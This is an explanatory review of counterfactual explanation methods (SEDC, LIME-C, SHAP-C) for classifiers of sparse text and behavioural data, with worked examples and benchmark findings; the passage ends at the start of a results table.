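# Counterfactual explanations for models that classify text and behaviour

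## What a counterfactual explanation is, and why text and behaviour are hard cases

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed a model's decision in a particular case. For example, a rejected loan applicant might learn that the bank's system would have approved the loan if their income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000. Counterfactual explanations also suit models that read text, such as spam filters, and models that use behavioural data, meaning records of what people did, such as the films they watched, the pages they liked, the things they bought and the sites they visited. For these models, the explanation is usually a set of words or actions whose removal would have changed the decision.

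Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data*, give the example of a model that predicts users' gender from the films they have watched. The model classifies a user called Sam as "male". If *Die Hard*, *Taxi Driver* and *Mission Impossible* are removed from Sam's list and every other film stays, the prediction is no longer "male". Those three titles are the explanation. It doesn't describe the model's internals, and Sam can understand it without any knowledge of machine learning.

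### The nearest input with a different outcome

Write *x* for the input at hand and *f* for the model, taken as a function from inputs to decisions. The counterfactual is the nearest input on which the model decides differently:

$$x^* = \arg\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x') \neq f(x)$$

Most classifiers compute a score *s(x)*, such as the probability that the user is male, and compare it with a threshold *t*. The decision is "male" when *s(x)* ≥ *t*, so the change to Sam's list has to bring the score below *t*, but it doesn't matter how far below. Whoever runs the system picks the threshold, and moving it can alter the explanation even if every score stays the same.

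That leaves *d*, the distance, which settles what counts as a small change. A good deal hangs on it, as Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, found. They look for *x'* by minimising

$$\lambda \, (s(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

where *y'* is the score they want, and they raise λ step by step until the score comes close enough to *y'*. One of their tests used a small neural network that predicts first-year law school grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam score and race. For a student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, they asked what would bring the prediction up to the average. Under plain squared distance the answer was a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4. Exam scores span a much wider range than grades do, so this distance made grades the cheap thing to change. Once they rescaled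 each feature by its spread, the answer became a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1.

Wachter and colleagues recommend a distance that divides each feature's absolute change by that feature's median absolute deviation (the median gap between people's values and the middle value), then adds up the results. Minimising this distance tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps explanations short. The formula fails on film lists, where each feature can only be 0 or 1. Barring an exact tie, more than half of the users share one value, so the median absolute deviation is zero and the formula divides by zero.

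Ramon and colleagues instead compare the original list and the shortened one by cosine similarity, treating both as strings of zeros and ones. If Sam has watched *m* films and *k* of them are removed, the similarity is √((*m* − *k*)/*m*). It depends only on how many films are removed, so the nearest counterfactual is the one that removes the fewest. Among sets of removed films of the same size, they prefer the one that lowers the score most.

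The distance and the number of changes are the same only for yes-or-no data. On a loan form they are separate, because one large change to income might have the same effect on the decision as five slight changes across the form. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, therefore separates proximity (the distance) from sparsity (the number of features changed), and the benchmark library *CEL* (2026) scores each separately.

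Software seldom proves that it has found the nearest *x'*, because search algorithms rely on heuristics, as *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) points out. If *x\** is known to be the nearest, then every permitted input closer to *x* gets the same decision as *x*. Without that proof, a counterfactual shows only that the decision is different at one particular input.

### Valid, irreducible and minimum-size

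A counterfactual is *valid* if the model gives a different output for the changed input. (Benchmarks such as CEL also use "validity" for the share of attempts that pass this test.) Validity alone is easy to achieve. Deleting Sam's entire list would probably change the prediction too, but Ramon and colleagues rightly call such an explanation trivial.

Martens and Provost (2014), in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, therefore define an explanation more strictly, as a set of words from the document that meets two conditions: removing all of them changes the document's class, and removing only some of them does not. A set that meets both conditions is *irreducible*. It is *minimum-size* if removing fewer words, from anywhere in the document, never changes the class.

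An invented example shows how the two terms differ. Suppose Sam has watched five films, A to E, which add 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1 points to the score, and that "male" requires at least 6. The score is 10, so changing the classification requires removing films worth more than 4 points in total. No single film is worth that much, but A and B together are worth 5, so {A, B} is minimum-size. Removing {B, C, D} takes away 6 points, and putting any one of the three back returns the score to 6, which is enough for "male". That set is therefore irreducible, although it is larger than {A, B}. {A, B, E} is valid but not irreducible, because removing A and B is enough without E.

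Every minimum-size set is irreducible, because any smaller part that flipped the decision would be a smaller set that works. Martens and Provost call irreducible sets "minimal", while other writers use the word for the smallest number of changes. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) treats methods that aim for irreducible sets and methods that aim for the fewest changes as different explainers.

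Sam's invented list also has more than one explanation. A and C would have worked as well as A and B, and {B, C, D} doesn't include film A, the heaviest of the five. Wachter and colleagues make this point about race. If the nearest counterfactual changes an applicant's race, the decision depended on race, but a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because it covers only some of the things a decision depends on.

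The usual alternative is a feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its contribution to the score. The best-known methods are LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for many altered copies of the input, and SHAP, which estimates a feature's average effect over the different orders in which the features could be added. For Sam, either would give a ranking of films with a weight beside each, but the ranking wouldn't show how many of those films would be enough to change the result. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) gives the example of a refused credit application where income and loan amount have the largest weights. The weights don't show whether changing one of them would have been enough, whether both would have had to change, or whether even changing both would have been too little. Decisions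 with identical weights can have different counterfactuals. A counterfactual does show which changes would have been enough, but it doesn't give the attribution's view of all the features at once, including those that moved the score in the opposite direction.

### Many possible features, few active ones

Every loan applicant has an income, an age and a requested sum, and the form has few other fields. Martens and Provost note that the median data set in one popular benchmark collection has 18.5 variables. Text and behaviour need a feature for every word in the vocabulary or every film in the catalogue, and any one document or person uses a sliver of them. Ramon and colleagues worked with 13 such data sets, of which these are five:

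| Data set | What the model predicts | Possible features | Share of values that are zero | Average active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecommerce | gender | 21,880 | 99.99% | 3 |
| Yahoo Movies | gender | 11,915 | 99.76% | 25 |
| 20 Newsgroups (text) | whether the topic is atheism | 41,356 | 99.84% | 68 |
| Facebook | gender | 122,924 | 99.94% | 83 |
| MovieLens 1M | gender | 3,706 | 95.53% | 168 |

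A feature is *active* if its value is not zero for the case at hand, such as a word that occurs in the document or a page that the user liked. The averages in the table are over the cases that a linear model placed in the class of interest. Data with so many zeros are called sparse. Sparsity in an explanation has a different meaning and refers to how few features change.

Explanations that work by removing features can ignore the zeros, because only active features can be removed. For the average Facebook user in the table, this cuts the candidates from 122,924 to 83. Those 83 features still have about 10²⁵ subsets, far too many to try them all, so Martens and Provost devised a best-first search called SEDC.

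A linear text classifier has one coefficient per word, which can be too many to read. Martens and Provost studied one using 25,706 web pages, half of them with adult content, which a firm had collected to help advertisers keep their adverts off such pages. The vocabulary had 73,730 words, and the classifier was right on 96.2 percent of the test pages. Listing only the words with the largest coefficients still doesn't give a short explanation, because the list needs more than 700 words before it includes "porn" and more than 10,000 before it includes "xxx". Martens and Provost also measured how many pages such a list could explain, counting a page if removing some of the listed words from it would change its class. The list needed more than 2,000 words to explain half of the pages.

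Adult pages differ so much in their wording that each is classified by a different handful of words, most of which don't appear on the next page. A word's coefficient is also of little use until it is multiplied by the word's value in the document, which in this data set depended on how often the word occurs there and how rare it is elsewhere. Doing this for every word on a page gives a useful ranking, but someone still has to decide whether to show the top five or the top fifty. Martens and Provost remove words in ranked order until the class changes, and the removed words are a counterfactual explanation. They also tried to summarise the whole model in a simpler one, but the decision tree they extracted to imitate their classifier had 327 nodes and still disagreed with it on 13 percent of cases.

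Some of these data are also ordered. Martens and Provost treat a document as a bag of words, which records word counts but not their order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" are the same input. Many models, however, process words or clicks in sequence. For these models, a deletion removes evidence but also joins items that were not adjacent before, and it may leave a sentence that nobody would write. Wachter and colleagues, discussing images, insist that it is at least as important for a counterfactual to come from a *possible* world as from a close one. This condition is easier to forget with a bag of words than with a sentence, because a shorter bag looks much like any other bag.

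### Where the idea comes from

Explanation by removal first appeared in a March 2011 working paper, Martens and Provost's *Explaining Documents' Classifications*, which grew into the 2014 article. Wachter and colleagues gave the idea its general form in 2017 and made a legal argument for offering such explanations under European data protection law. They name Martens and Provost's work as the closest earlier work in machine learning, but consider it tied to documents, with a heuristic that would not easily extend to continuous variables or even to adding words. Fernández-Loría and colleagues, Provost among them, call this a misreading. They argue that the 2014 definition covers any kind of data if "remove the word" is replaced with "set the feature to a reference value", such as the average income. They are right about the definition, but the algorithm published in 2014 only sets features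 to zero.

The "closest possible world" in Wachter and colleagues' account is the philosopher David Lewis's notion, from 1973. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) states it, "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true when some world with both A and C is closer to the actual world than any world with A but without C. (Lewis also counts it true if A is impossible.) Philosophers have never agreed on how to measure closeness between worlds. Someone explaining a model also has to choose a measure of closeness, which they do by specifying the distance function *d*.

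The other source is work on why-questions. Lipton argues in *Making a Difference* that many of them have the form "why this rather than that?" A drought may explain why India has a famine this year rather than in other years, while the government's failure to store food may explain why India rather than some other country has one. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, adopts Lipton's terms, *fact* for what happened and *foil* for what did not, and warns against confusing the foil with a counterfactual cause. In Sam's case the foil is the outcome "not male", and the counterfactual is the list without the three films. The foil is obvious when there are only two classes, but people often leave it unstated in conversation. *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (2026), a set of experiments on how people and language models infer the missing foil, suggests that chatbot users may have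 to state it explicitly.

Lipton also describes the ideal experiment for answering a why-question, which is to compare the case with itself in a nearby world where the outcome was different. Doctors can't do this with a sick patient, so they look for a similar person who stayed well, but anyone who can submit inputs to a model can do it. The search does start by asking what would have been different earlier if the outcome had been different. Lipton agrees with Lewis that such backward questions are badly indeterminate in ordinary life. For example, if a match had not lit, it is unclear whether anyone would have struck it. Fixing *f* and *d* beforehand removes all of the indeterminacy except ties. The result is a forward claim, that the output would have changed without these films, which one run of the model can confirm.

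That run tests a claim about the model, not about the world. Taking *Die Hard* off the list changes the prediction but not Sam's gender, and it is no evidence that action films have anything to do with being a man. Wachter and colleagues give the example of someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn. The star sign explains the trust, whether or not Capricorns are trustworthy. Martens and Provost add that when a model fits its subject well, its explanations can also teach something about the subject. One of their pages was classified as adult partly because it contained the word "welcome". This looked like a mistake until they considered that such sites open with a page that welcomes visitors and asks them to confirm that they are adults.

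## Choosing the question and what may be changed

Before searching Sam's film list for titles to remove, someone has to decide which output to explain, which alternative to compare it with, and what removing a film means for the model's input. These choices greatly affect the result. For example, one refused loan discussed below has fifteen counterfactual explanations under one choice and only one under another.

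### The score or the decision

A model's score and the decision based on it may concern different things. Fernández-Loría and colleagues point out that a lender may accept an applicant who is fairly likely to default if the interest rate is high enough. "Why is my risk score so high?" and "Why did you refuse me?" are therefore different questions, and a feature can matter to one but not the other.

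They show this with an invented system that has three yes-or-no features, all present in the case at hand, and computes the score

$$A_1 + A_2 + 10A_1A_3 + 10A_2A_3$$

The system acts if the score is at least 1. Here the score is 22, and SHAP gives *A*₁, *A*₂ and *A*₃ weights of 6, 6 and 10. Removing *A*₃, the feature with the largest weight, leaves a score of 2, so the system still acts. The score stays at least 1 as long as *A*₁ or *A*₂ is present and falls to 0 if both are removed, whether or not *A*₃ is present. The only counterfactual explanation is therefore {*A*₁, *A*₂}.

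An obvious repair is to apply SHAP to the decision, coded as 1 if the system acts and 0 if it doesn't. The weight of *A*₃ then falls to zero, as it should. The weights still don't show how the features combine, though. These three systems all have the same ones:

| Score (the system acts at 1 or more) | SHAP weights for the decision | Irreducible sets that change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| *A*₁ + *A*₂ + 10*A*₁*A*₃ + 10*A*₂*A*₃ | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | {*A*₁, *A*₂} |
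| *A*₁*A*₂ | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | {*A*₁} and {*A*₂} |
| *A*₁ + *A*₂ − 2*A*₁*A*₂ − *A*₁*A*₃ − *A*₂*A*₃ + 3*A*₁*A*₂*A*₃ | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | {*A*₁}, {*A*₂} and {*A*₃} |

In the last system, *A*₃ has a weight of zero, yet removing it is enough to change the decision. The weight is zero because it is an average over the six orders in which the features could be added. Adding *A*₃ switches the decision on in two of those orders, switches it off in two and has no effect in the other two. But the person asking about this decision already has *A*₁ and *A*₂, and when both are present the decision depends on *A*₃.

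Fernández-Loría and colleagues built these formulas as illustrations, but their case studies show that real data can produce the same behaviour, though not how often. In one, they trained a model on loans from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lending platform, and simulated a lender that refuses anyone whose estimated probability of default is above 23 percent. For one refused applicant, they allowed only the loan amount and the income to change. Either change alone would have reversed the refusal, and SHAP gave each a weight of 0.5. When they lowered the cutoff by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant needed both changes, but the weights stayed the same.

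Another case study concerns a veterans' organisation choosing which households to ask for donations. One model estimates the probability that a household will give, and a second estimates the amount. The system selects the 5 percent of households for which the product of the two estimates is largest. For one selected household, the average size of past gifts appears in all six counterfactual explanations, although its SHAP weight in the model of the amount was negative. A feature for male veterans had one of the largest weights but appears in none of the explanations. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SHAP, because the weights were computed to explain the two predictions, while the counterfactuals explain the decision. But anyone who explains a decision by listing the model's feature weights is also explaining a prediction in place of the decision.

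The study of Facebook Likes shows a different weakness. Its model uses Likes of 10,822 pages to estimate how likely a user is to be over 50. An imaginary advertiser targets the 1 percent of users with the highest estimates, which puts the threshold at 41.1 percent. One of the targeted users was 34, had liked 64 pages and had an estimate of 42 percent. Over five runs of SHAP, the three pages with the largest weights kept changing, and only Paul McCartney was in the top three every time. SHAP estimates its weights from a sample of feature combinations, and the top three became stable once the sample was eight times larger, so the instability came from too little computation. The counterfactual search took a tenth of a second. It found that removing the Like for any one of Paul McCartney, Elvis Presley, Neil Young, Leonard Cohen or the site Brain Pickings would have put the user below the threshold.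 Removing one Like was enough because the user's estimate was less than one percentage point above the threshold.

Feature attributions can still explain scores, which is what their designers made them for. If a bank's analyst wants to know what raises an applicant's estimated risk, and no decision depends on that estimate yet, there is no decision for a counterfactual to change.

### Why the model flagged a page, and why it didn't

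Martens and Provost distinguish the class of interest, such as "adult content", from the default class, which a model assigns when there is no evidence for any other. If someone asks why the model flagged a page, the answer is a set of words on that page. When the model doesn't flag a page, the answer is often that the page had none of the many combinations of words that would have led to a flag. That answer applies equally to pages as different as a recipe and a weather forecast, so it doesn't explain the result for either page.

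If an innocent page contains a few suspicious words, a search may still return an explanation, because deleting nearly everything else can lead the model to flag what remains. The explanation is valid but, as Martens and Provost say of such cases, fairly meaningless.

The question is more useful when the model should have flagged the page. Perhaps no words on the page carry weight in the model, or all the words that do favour the default class. Removing words can't help then, and a developer learns that the model's vocabulary or training data has a gap. In other cases the page contains suspicious words, but others outweigh them. Martens and Provost's classifier missed 46 adult pages in its test set, and they found explanations for all 46. One page with 198 different words would have been flagged without "watch" and "bikini", and another without "policy", "gear", "found" and "blog". A low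 weight for "bikini" makes sense on swimwear sites. But Martens and Provost suggest that the training data may have had too few pages that mix bikinis with nudity, which is a good lead for someone repairing the classifier.

Default decisions occasionally have short explanations. In an example from Fernández-Loría and colleagues, a fraud detector allows a card payment made abroad because the cardholder had reported a trip. The trip report is evidence for the default decision, and without it the system would have flagged the payment.

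For models of words or Likes, running the model on an empty document or list shows which class is the default. This is worth doing even when neither class looks like a default, as with Sam's gender. If the model returns "male" for someone who has watched nothing, there may be no set of films whose removal changes a "male" prediction. When there are more than two classes, the person asking should also name the alternative they have in mind. Martens and Provost's definition accepts any change of class, so an explanation of why a news story was classified as "politics" might show what would move it to "religion" when the reader wanted to know why it wasn't classified as "sport".

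### What "removed" means

A model with 10,822 inputs needs a value for each of them, so removing a feature means replacing its value with another. Zero is the obvious replacement for words, because deleting every occurrence of a word sets its value to zero whether the model uses presence, counts or weighted counts. Zero also works for Likes, because it is the value for a user who never liked the page.

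Replacing a value with zero works badly for a loan application, because having an income of zero is different from having no information about income. Fernández-Loría and colleagues let the replacement value depend on the problem. In a fraud case, for example, removing the evidence of a foreign payment could mean replacing its location with the cardholder's home country, and an unusual kind of purchase could be replaced with the cardholder's most common kind.

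On sparse data, several of these options give the same value. In *The Impact of Cloaking Digital Footprints on User Privacy and Personalization*, Goethals, Matz and colleagues (2023) replace each Like with the median value in the training data. No Facebook page has Likes from a majority of users, so the median and the most common value are always zero, but the mean is not. For a page with 1,000 Likes among the 587,745 users in Fernández-Loría and colleagues' sample, the mean would be about 0.0017, a value no real user can have.

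Different replacement values can give different explanations once the data record amounts. *Explainable AI for Psychological Profiling from Digital Footprints* (2021) explains predictions of personality from the spending of 6,408 people, and also uses the median as the replacement value. Replacing an amount below the median raises it, so the explanations include spending more as well as spending less. With zero as the replacement value, explanations could only remove spending, so they couldn't explain a prediction that rested on how little someone spent on something. The study says that the replacement value must therefore accompany the explanation, although it doesn't compare different values on the same people.

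Fernández-Loría and colleagues do make that comparison, on four refused loans. They replaced each feature first with its average over all applicants, and then with an expected value estimated from the applicant's other features by a regression fitted to applicants the system would approve. The table shows how far each application was from the two values.

| Refused loan | Amount, against the average | Amount, against the expected value | Income, against the average | Income, against the expected value |
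|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +$16,122 | +$123 | −$9,065 | −$32,568 |
| 2 | +$15,722 | +$79 | −$9,065 | −$85,302 |
| 3 | +$6,672 | −$13 | −$27,065 | −$29,903 |
| 4 | +$12,372 | +$1 | −$15,065 | −$32,926 |

With averages, loan 1 had six explanations and loan 4 had fifteen, and for both, a smaller loan alone would have changed the decision. With expected values, each had only one explanation: the applicant's income was too low.

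The regression predicted roughly the amount the applicant had asked for because one of its inputs was the monthly instalment. All the loans in the sample run for three years at 13 percent interest, so the amount borrowed and the instalment determine each other almost exactly. Fernández-Loría and colleagues instead take the prediction to mean that similar applicants had asked for similar amounts. Replacing features with their averages also causes problems with this pair. One explanation for loan 1 cuts the amount from $28,000 to the average of about $11,900 but leaves the monthly instalment unchanged, and no lender offers such a loan. When one feature determines another, they should change together.

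So the comparison shows that explanations depend heavily on the replacement value, but it is weaker evidence that expected values give better explanations. Which value is best also depends on who is asking. Fernández-Loría and colleagues suggest that averages may suit an investor deciding whether to fund a loan. They would not suit a 20-year-old borrowing for tuition, whose credit history is short compared with the average applicant's but normal for a student. A manager who buys customer data may instead want to know what the system would do if the firm stopped buying some of it. For that question, Fernández-Loría and colleagues propose using a model built without the corresponding features.

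### Removing, adding and leaving alone

Allowing additions greatly enlarges the search. The 34-year-old with 64 Likes has 2,016 pairs of pages that could be removed, but about 58 million pairs that could be added. Most additions that changed the decision would also be poor explanations, since the model didn't target or exclude this user because of any particular one of the 10,758 pages the user never liked.

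Removing words isn't always enough. An adult page that contains no word the model recognises as suspicious can only be flagged if words are added, and those words show what the model would have needed. Martens and Provost also mention classification trees, which may assign a document to a class partly because it lacks a certain word. An explanation that can only remove words can't include that reason.

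For amounts, one must also choose whether to replace a value or adjust it. An applicant who learns that the loan was larger than average still doesn't know how much the bank would have lent. Fernández-Loría and colleagues acknowledge this and say that it calls for another kind of counterfactual, the smallest adjustment that changes the decision, which is the kind Wachter and colleagues look for.

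Some features should perhaps not change at all. A man warned that he is at high risk of a heart attack can't do much with the fact that the system would not have warned a woman with the same readings, even if that is true. Fernández-Loría and colleagues handle this by giving every change a cost and looking first for the changes that lower the score most per unit of cost. An infinite cost rules a feature out. The costs don't have to measure effort. In the Likes study, they gave obscure pages higher costs because a reader may not recognise them. One user's explanation had originally consisted of two pages with fewer than 4,000 Likes each, one of them about the spelling of "they're", "their" and "there". The new costs changed it to *Star Trek* and a breast cancer awareness page, both with more than 11,000. For some other users, the explanation with familiar pages was longer.

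Barring a counterfactual from changing a feature doesn't stop the model from using that feature, so Wachter and colleagues' warning about race applies to sex here too. Anyone checking the system for discrimination should allow such features to change, even if a patient or applicant would find other counterfactuals more useful.

### Words, phrases and groups

The explanation also needs a unit to remove. Martens and Provost use "words" as shorthand for everything a text model might count, including phrases and items of metadata. Single words keep explanations precise, since the search can pick out just the ones that matter, but they lack context. The explanation for one of their adult pages is "searches", "nude", "domain" and "adult", where "searches" and "domain" mean little without the sentences around them. Phrases are easier to understand but may include words that had no effect. It also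 matters whether a word is removed everywhere or only in one place. Martens and Provost delete all its occurrences, whereas deleting a phrase from one sentence may only lower the counts of its words.

A single purchase or Like, like a word out of context, is hard to interpret, and behavioural data has no surrounding sentence to supply the context. One remedy is to group related actions into *metafeatures*, such as all Facebook pages about machine learning or all visits to concert halls. In *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data*, Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2020) used ready-made categories for two data sets, 18 for films and 50 for Facebook pages. For all nine of their data sets, they also derived groups automatically, using a matrix factorisation that finds features that tend to occur together. Each feature goes into the group where it has the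 largest weight, and a user's value for a group is the share of that user's actions that fall into it.

They then trained small decision trees to imitate a classifier, once with the original features and once with the automatic groups. The trees with groups agreed with the classifier more often on eight of the nine data sets, and the average gain across all nine was about 6 percentage points. On data from the photo site Flickr, agreement rose from 63 to 84 percent. The exception was 20 Newsgroups, where the difference was tiny. On Facebook data, ready-made categories beat single pages but not the automatic groups, and on the film data they did worse than single films.

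The main limitation of this experiment is that the trees describe a whole model, so it provides only indirect evidence about counterfactuals for single decisions. The trees were also about as sensitive to small changes in the training data with groups as without them. Ramon and colleagues assumed, without testing, that people would understand the automatic groups. Someone has to name each group by looking at its most heavily weighted members. Using too few groups makes the categories vague, while using too many produces near-duplicates.

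For a single decision, grouping makes the explanation shorter to state but removes more than it has to. Take the invented list from earlier, where films A to E add 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1 points and Sam's score has to fall from 10 to below 6. If A, B and C are all action films, then "without the action films, the prediction would not have been 'male'" is valid and consists of one change. At the level of films it isn't irreducible, because A and B are enough. Whether an explanation is irreducible or minimum-size therefore depends on the unit. (Groups have another use in hiding data from a model, where Goethals and colleagues found that hiding whole groups protects users for longer.)

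Whatever the unit, people have to be able to understand it. Martens and Provost give the example of a firm that classifies web users by the pages they visit and, to protect privacy, irreversibly hashes every address into a code before training the model. The search still works, and may find that without codes 7f3a and c09e the user would have been in another class. That set can be valid, irreducible and even minimum-size, but it explains nothing to the user or the firm because nobody can tell which pages the codes stand for. A better search method can't recover the addresses, so a firm that expects to explain its decisions has to choose units people can understand before it trains the model.

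### What to state with an explanation

Anyone who gives a counterfactual explanation should state:

- the decision it explains, with the threshold or rule in force at the time;
- the class or decision it is compared with, and whether either one is the default;
- the value that replaced each changed feature and, if it is an average or an estimate, the group of people it comes from;
- whether features could be removed, added or adjusted, which ones had to stay as they were, and any costs that favoured some changes over others;
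- the unit of change and, for groups, who or what formed and named them.

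## Finding the smallest set of words or actions to remove

Once someone has chosen the question, producing the explanation is a search problem. Only the active features are candidates, and the aim is to find the fewest whose removal changes the decision. If *E* is the set of removed features and *x* ∖ *E* is the input without them, the problem is

$$\min_{E} \; |E| \quad \text{such that} \quad s(x \setminus E) < t$$

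Ramon and colleagues' 2019 preprint comparing search methods gives a different formula, which minimises the cosine similarity between the original list and the shortened one. Taken literally, this formula would favour removing as much as possible, but the surrounding text makes clear that they want the fewest removals, as above.

### Trying every combination

The obvious method is to try removing each feature on its own, then every pair, then every set of three, and so on until a set works. This always finds a set of the minimum size. Ramon and colleagues tried it on a MovieLens user who had watched 34 films and whom a logistic regression classified as male. The smallest explanation had six films, and finding it took 117 minutes. The search had to rule out all 331,211 sets of up to five films before it reached the 1,344,904 sets of six. For a second user, with 151 films, the program ran out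 of memory after testing the roughly 20.8 million sets of four. The next round would have had 612 million sets.

Complete search is still practical for very short inputs. Martens and Provost suggest search queries and Twitter posts as examples. Three Likes give only seven sets to try.

### How SEDC searches

SEDC, a best-first search that Martens and Provost published in 2014, tests far fewer sets than an exhaustive search. It uses only the model's score, so it works with any classifier that produces one.

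1. Remove each active feature on its own and record the new score. Any removal that changes the class is an explanation.
2. From all the sets that have not changed the class, pick the one whose removal lowers the score most.
3. Extend that set by each remaining active feature in turn, and score each result. Skip any set that contains an explanation already found.
4. Record the sets that change the class, add the others to the pool, and go back to step 2 until the search reaches its limit.

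Take an invented user with five films whose weights are 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and −0.3. The intercept is −0.7 and the threshold is 0, so the score is 1.2 and the model predicts "male". The search goes like this:

| Set expanded | Sets tested, with the score after removal | Explanations found |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | {1} 0.3, {2} 0.5, {3} 0.8, {4} 1.0, {5} 1.5 | none |
| {1} | {1, 2} −0.4, {1, 3} −0.1, {1, 4} 0.1, {1, 5} 0.6 | {1, 2} and {1, 3} |
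| {1, 4} | {1, 4, 5} 0.4 | none |
| {1, 4, 5} | nothing left to test | none |
| {2} | {2, 3} 0.1, {2, 4} 0.3, {2, 5} 0.8 | none |
| {2, 3} | {2, 3, 4} −0.1, {2, 3, 5} 0.4 | {2, 3, 4} |

The first two explanations appear after nine calls to the model and the third after fifteen. All three sets are irreducible, and the two that contain two films are minimum-size. Film 5 counts against "male", so removing it only raises the score, and it can't belong to any irreducible set. Removing films 1 and 3 changes the prediction, but removing films 1, 3 and 5 leaves a score of 0.2, which doesn't change it.

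When to stop searching depends on what the explanation is for. Martens and Provost kept searching until they had ten explanations per page. Ramon and colleagues stop after the first round that produces any explanations and return the one that lowers the score most, which is {1, 2} in this example. To find only the shortest explanations, one can add a branch-and-bound rule that discards every set longer than an explanation already found.

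The 2014 pseudocode for SEDC never removes an expanded set from the pool. In the example above, {1, 4} would remain the best candidate, and the search would expand it forever or until it hit its limit. Ramon and colleagues fixed this by adding a list of sets already expanded.

### Why the first answer is the smallest for a linear model

In a linear model, each active feature *j* contributes an amount *c<sub>j</sub>* to the score, equal to its weight times its value. Removing a set of features subtracts their contributions:

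$$s(x \setminus E) = s(x) - \sum_{j \in E} c_j$$

The features are numbered in decreasing order of contribution, so *c*₁ is the largest. Among all sets of *n* features, removing the first *n* lowers the score most. Let *k* be the smallest number for which removing the first *k* features changes the class. No set of fewer than *k* features can change it, because removing that set lowers the score no more than removing the same number of top features, which isn't enough.

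SEDC also finds this set directly. It starts with feature 1, and the best extension is always the next feature in the order. Each of the first *k* contributions is positive, because otherwise a shorter top set would have worked too, so each extension has a lower score than anything else in the pool. The first explanation SEDC finds therefore has *k* features, the fewest possible.

Martens and Provost first prove this for words that are either present or absent, then extend it to word counts and weighted counts, since deleting every occurrence of a word removes its whole contribution. The proof also covers logistic regression, because turning the score into a probability doesn't change the order. The guarantee doesn't extend to a classifier that compares separate linear scores for several classes, where removing one word can change all the scores at once.

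Without backtracking, finding *k* features among *m* takes *m* + (*m* − 1) + … + (*m* − *k* + 1) calls to the model. For the MovieLens user with 34 films and a six-film explanation, that is 189 calls, compared with more than 331,000 for complete search. If the weights are known, this search is unnecessary, because removing features in ranked order gives the same set. Ramon and colleagues call this shortcut lin-SEDC.

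### Where the search goes wrong

Suppose a model predicts "male" for anyone who has watched film A or film B, and ignores everything else. Sam has watched both, along with 98 other films. Removing either A or B alone leaves the score unchanged because the other is still there. Removing any one of the other 98 films also has no effect, so SEDC cannot distinguish A and B from the rest and has to pick a film at random.

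If the search picks A, the next round finds {A, B}. If it picks some other film C, the scores don't change and it has to pick at random again. Each pick has about a 2 percent chance of being a set that contains A or B, so a search limited to 50 expansions would fail a little more than a third of the time. The search may also return a set that is valid but not irreducible, such as {A, B, C}, which it finds if it expands {C, A}.

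SEDC can also return a set that is larger than necessary when the score isn't flat. In Fernández-Loría and colleagues' invented system with three features, the only irreducible set is {*A*₁, *A*₂}. But removing *A*₃ lowers the score much more than removing *A*₁ or *A*₂, so SEDC starts with *A*₃, and the first set it finds contains all three features.

Martens and Provost foresaw both problems and proposed two repairs. One is to put words back and see whether the class stays changed. In the last example, one more call to the model shows that *A*₃ can go back. The other is to look for shorter sets by swapping two words for one new word, then three for two, and so on. On their web pages, they never needed to put words back. Swapping shortened fewer than 1 percent of explanations, by one word each, and took up to two hours per explanation, so they reasonably dropped it. Putting words back takes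 so little compute that it is still worth doing, especially for models with more complicated interactions than theirs. Putting features back one at a time proves that a set is irreducible only if removing more features never undoes a change of class. Otherwise, proof requires testing every smaller subset.

### Ranking first and removing afterwards

Ramon and colleagues also apply lin-SEDC to the rankings that LIME and SHAP produce, removing features from the top until the class changes. They call the resulting methods LIME-C and SHAP-C.

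LIME-C makes 5,000 copies of the input, each with a random selection of active features removed, and runs the classifier on all of them. It then fits LIME's linear model, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. SHAP-C also uses 5,000 copies, but it starts with those missing very few features or nearly all of them, and weights the copies so that the fitted coefficients approximate Shapley values (the average effects that SHAP estimates). Both methods stop without an answer if they run out of features with positive coefficients.

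The either-or model is easier for these methods. Many of the random copies lack both A and B, and the score drops in exactly those copies, so both films get high weights and the other 98 get weights near zero. Like SEDC, these methods go wrong on the system with three features. SHAP gives *A*₃ the largest weight, so SHAP-C removes it first and ends up removing all three. SHAP-C needs the same check afterwards.

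LIME-C and SHAP-C call the model about 5,000 times whether the explanation has one feature or thirty. SEDC makes more calls with larger explanations and with more active features. For someone with 83 Likes, it needs 246 calls to find a three-Like explanation. With 229 active features, it passes 5,000 calls when the explanation reaches 23 features.

### The thirteen-dataset benchmark

*A Comparison of Instance-level Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (Ramon, Martens and colleagues, 2020), the published version of the 2019 preprint, is the main comparison of the three methods on sparse data. Martens and Provost, who devised SEDC, co-wrote it. Ramon and colleagues used ten behavioural data sets and three text data sets. They trained a linear and a nonlinear model on each, using logistic regression and a neural network for behaviour and two kinds of support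 vector machine for text. They classified the highest-scoring test cases as positive, in the same proportion as in the training data, and explained up to 300 of these per data set. Each explanation could have at most 30 features and take at most five minutes to compute. SEDC could expand at most 50 sets and stopped at the first explanation it found.

On the linear models, all three methods explained nearly everything: 99.3 percent of cases on average for SEDC, 98.6 for LIME-C and 97.3 for SHAP-C. The nonlinear models separated them more. These are the data sets where some method did notably badly:

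| Data set (nonlinear model) | What the model predicts | Average active features | SEDC | LIME-C | SHAP-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
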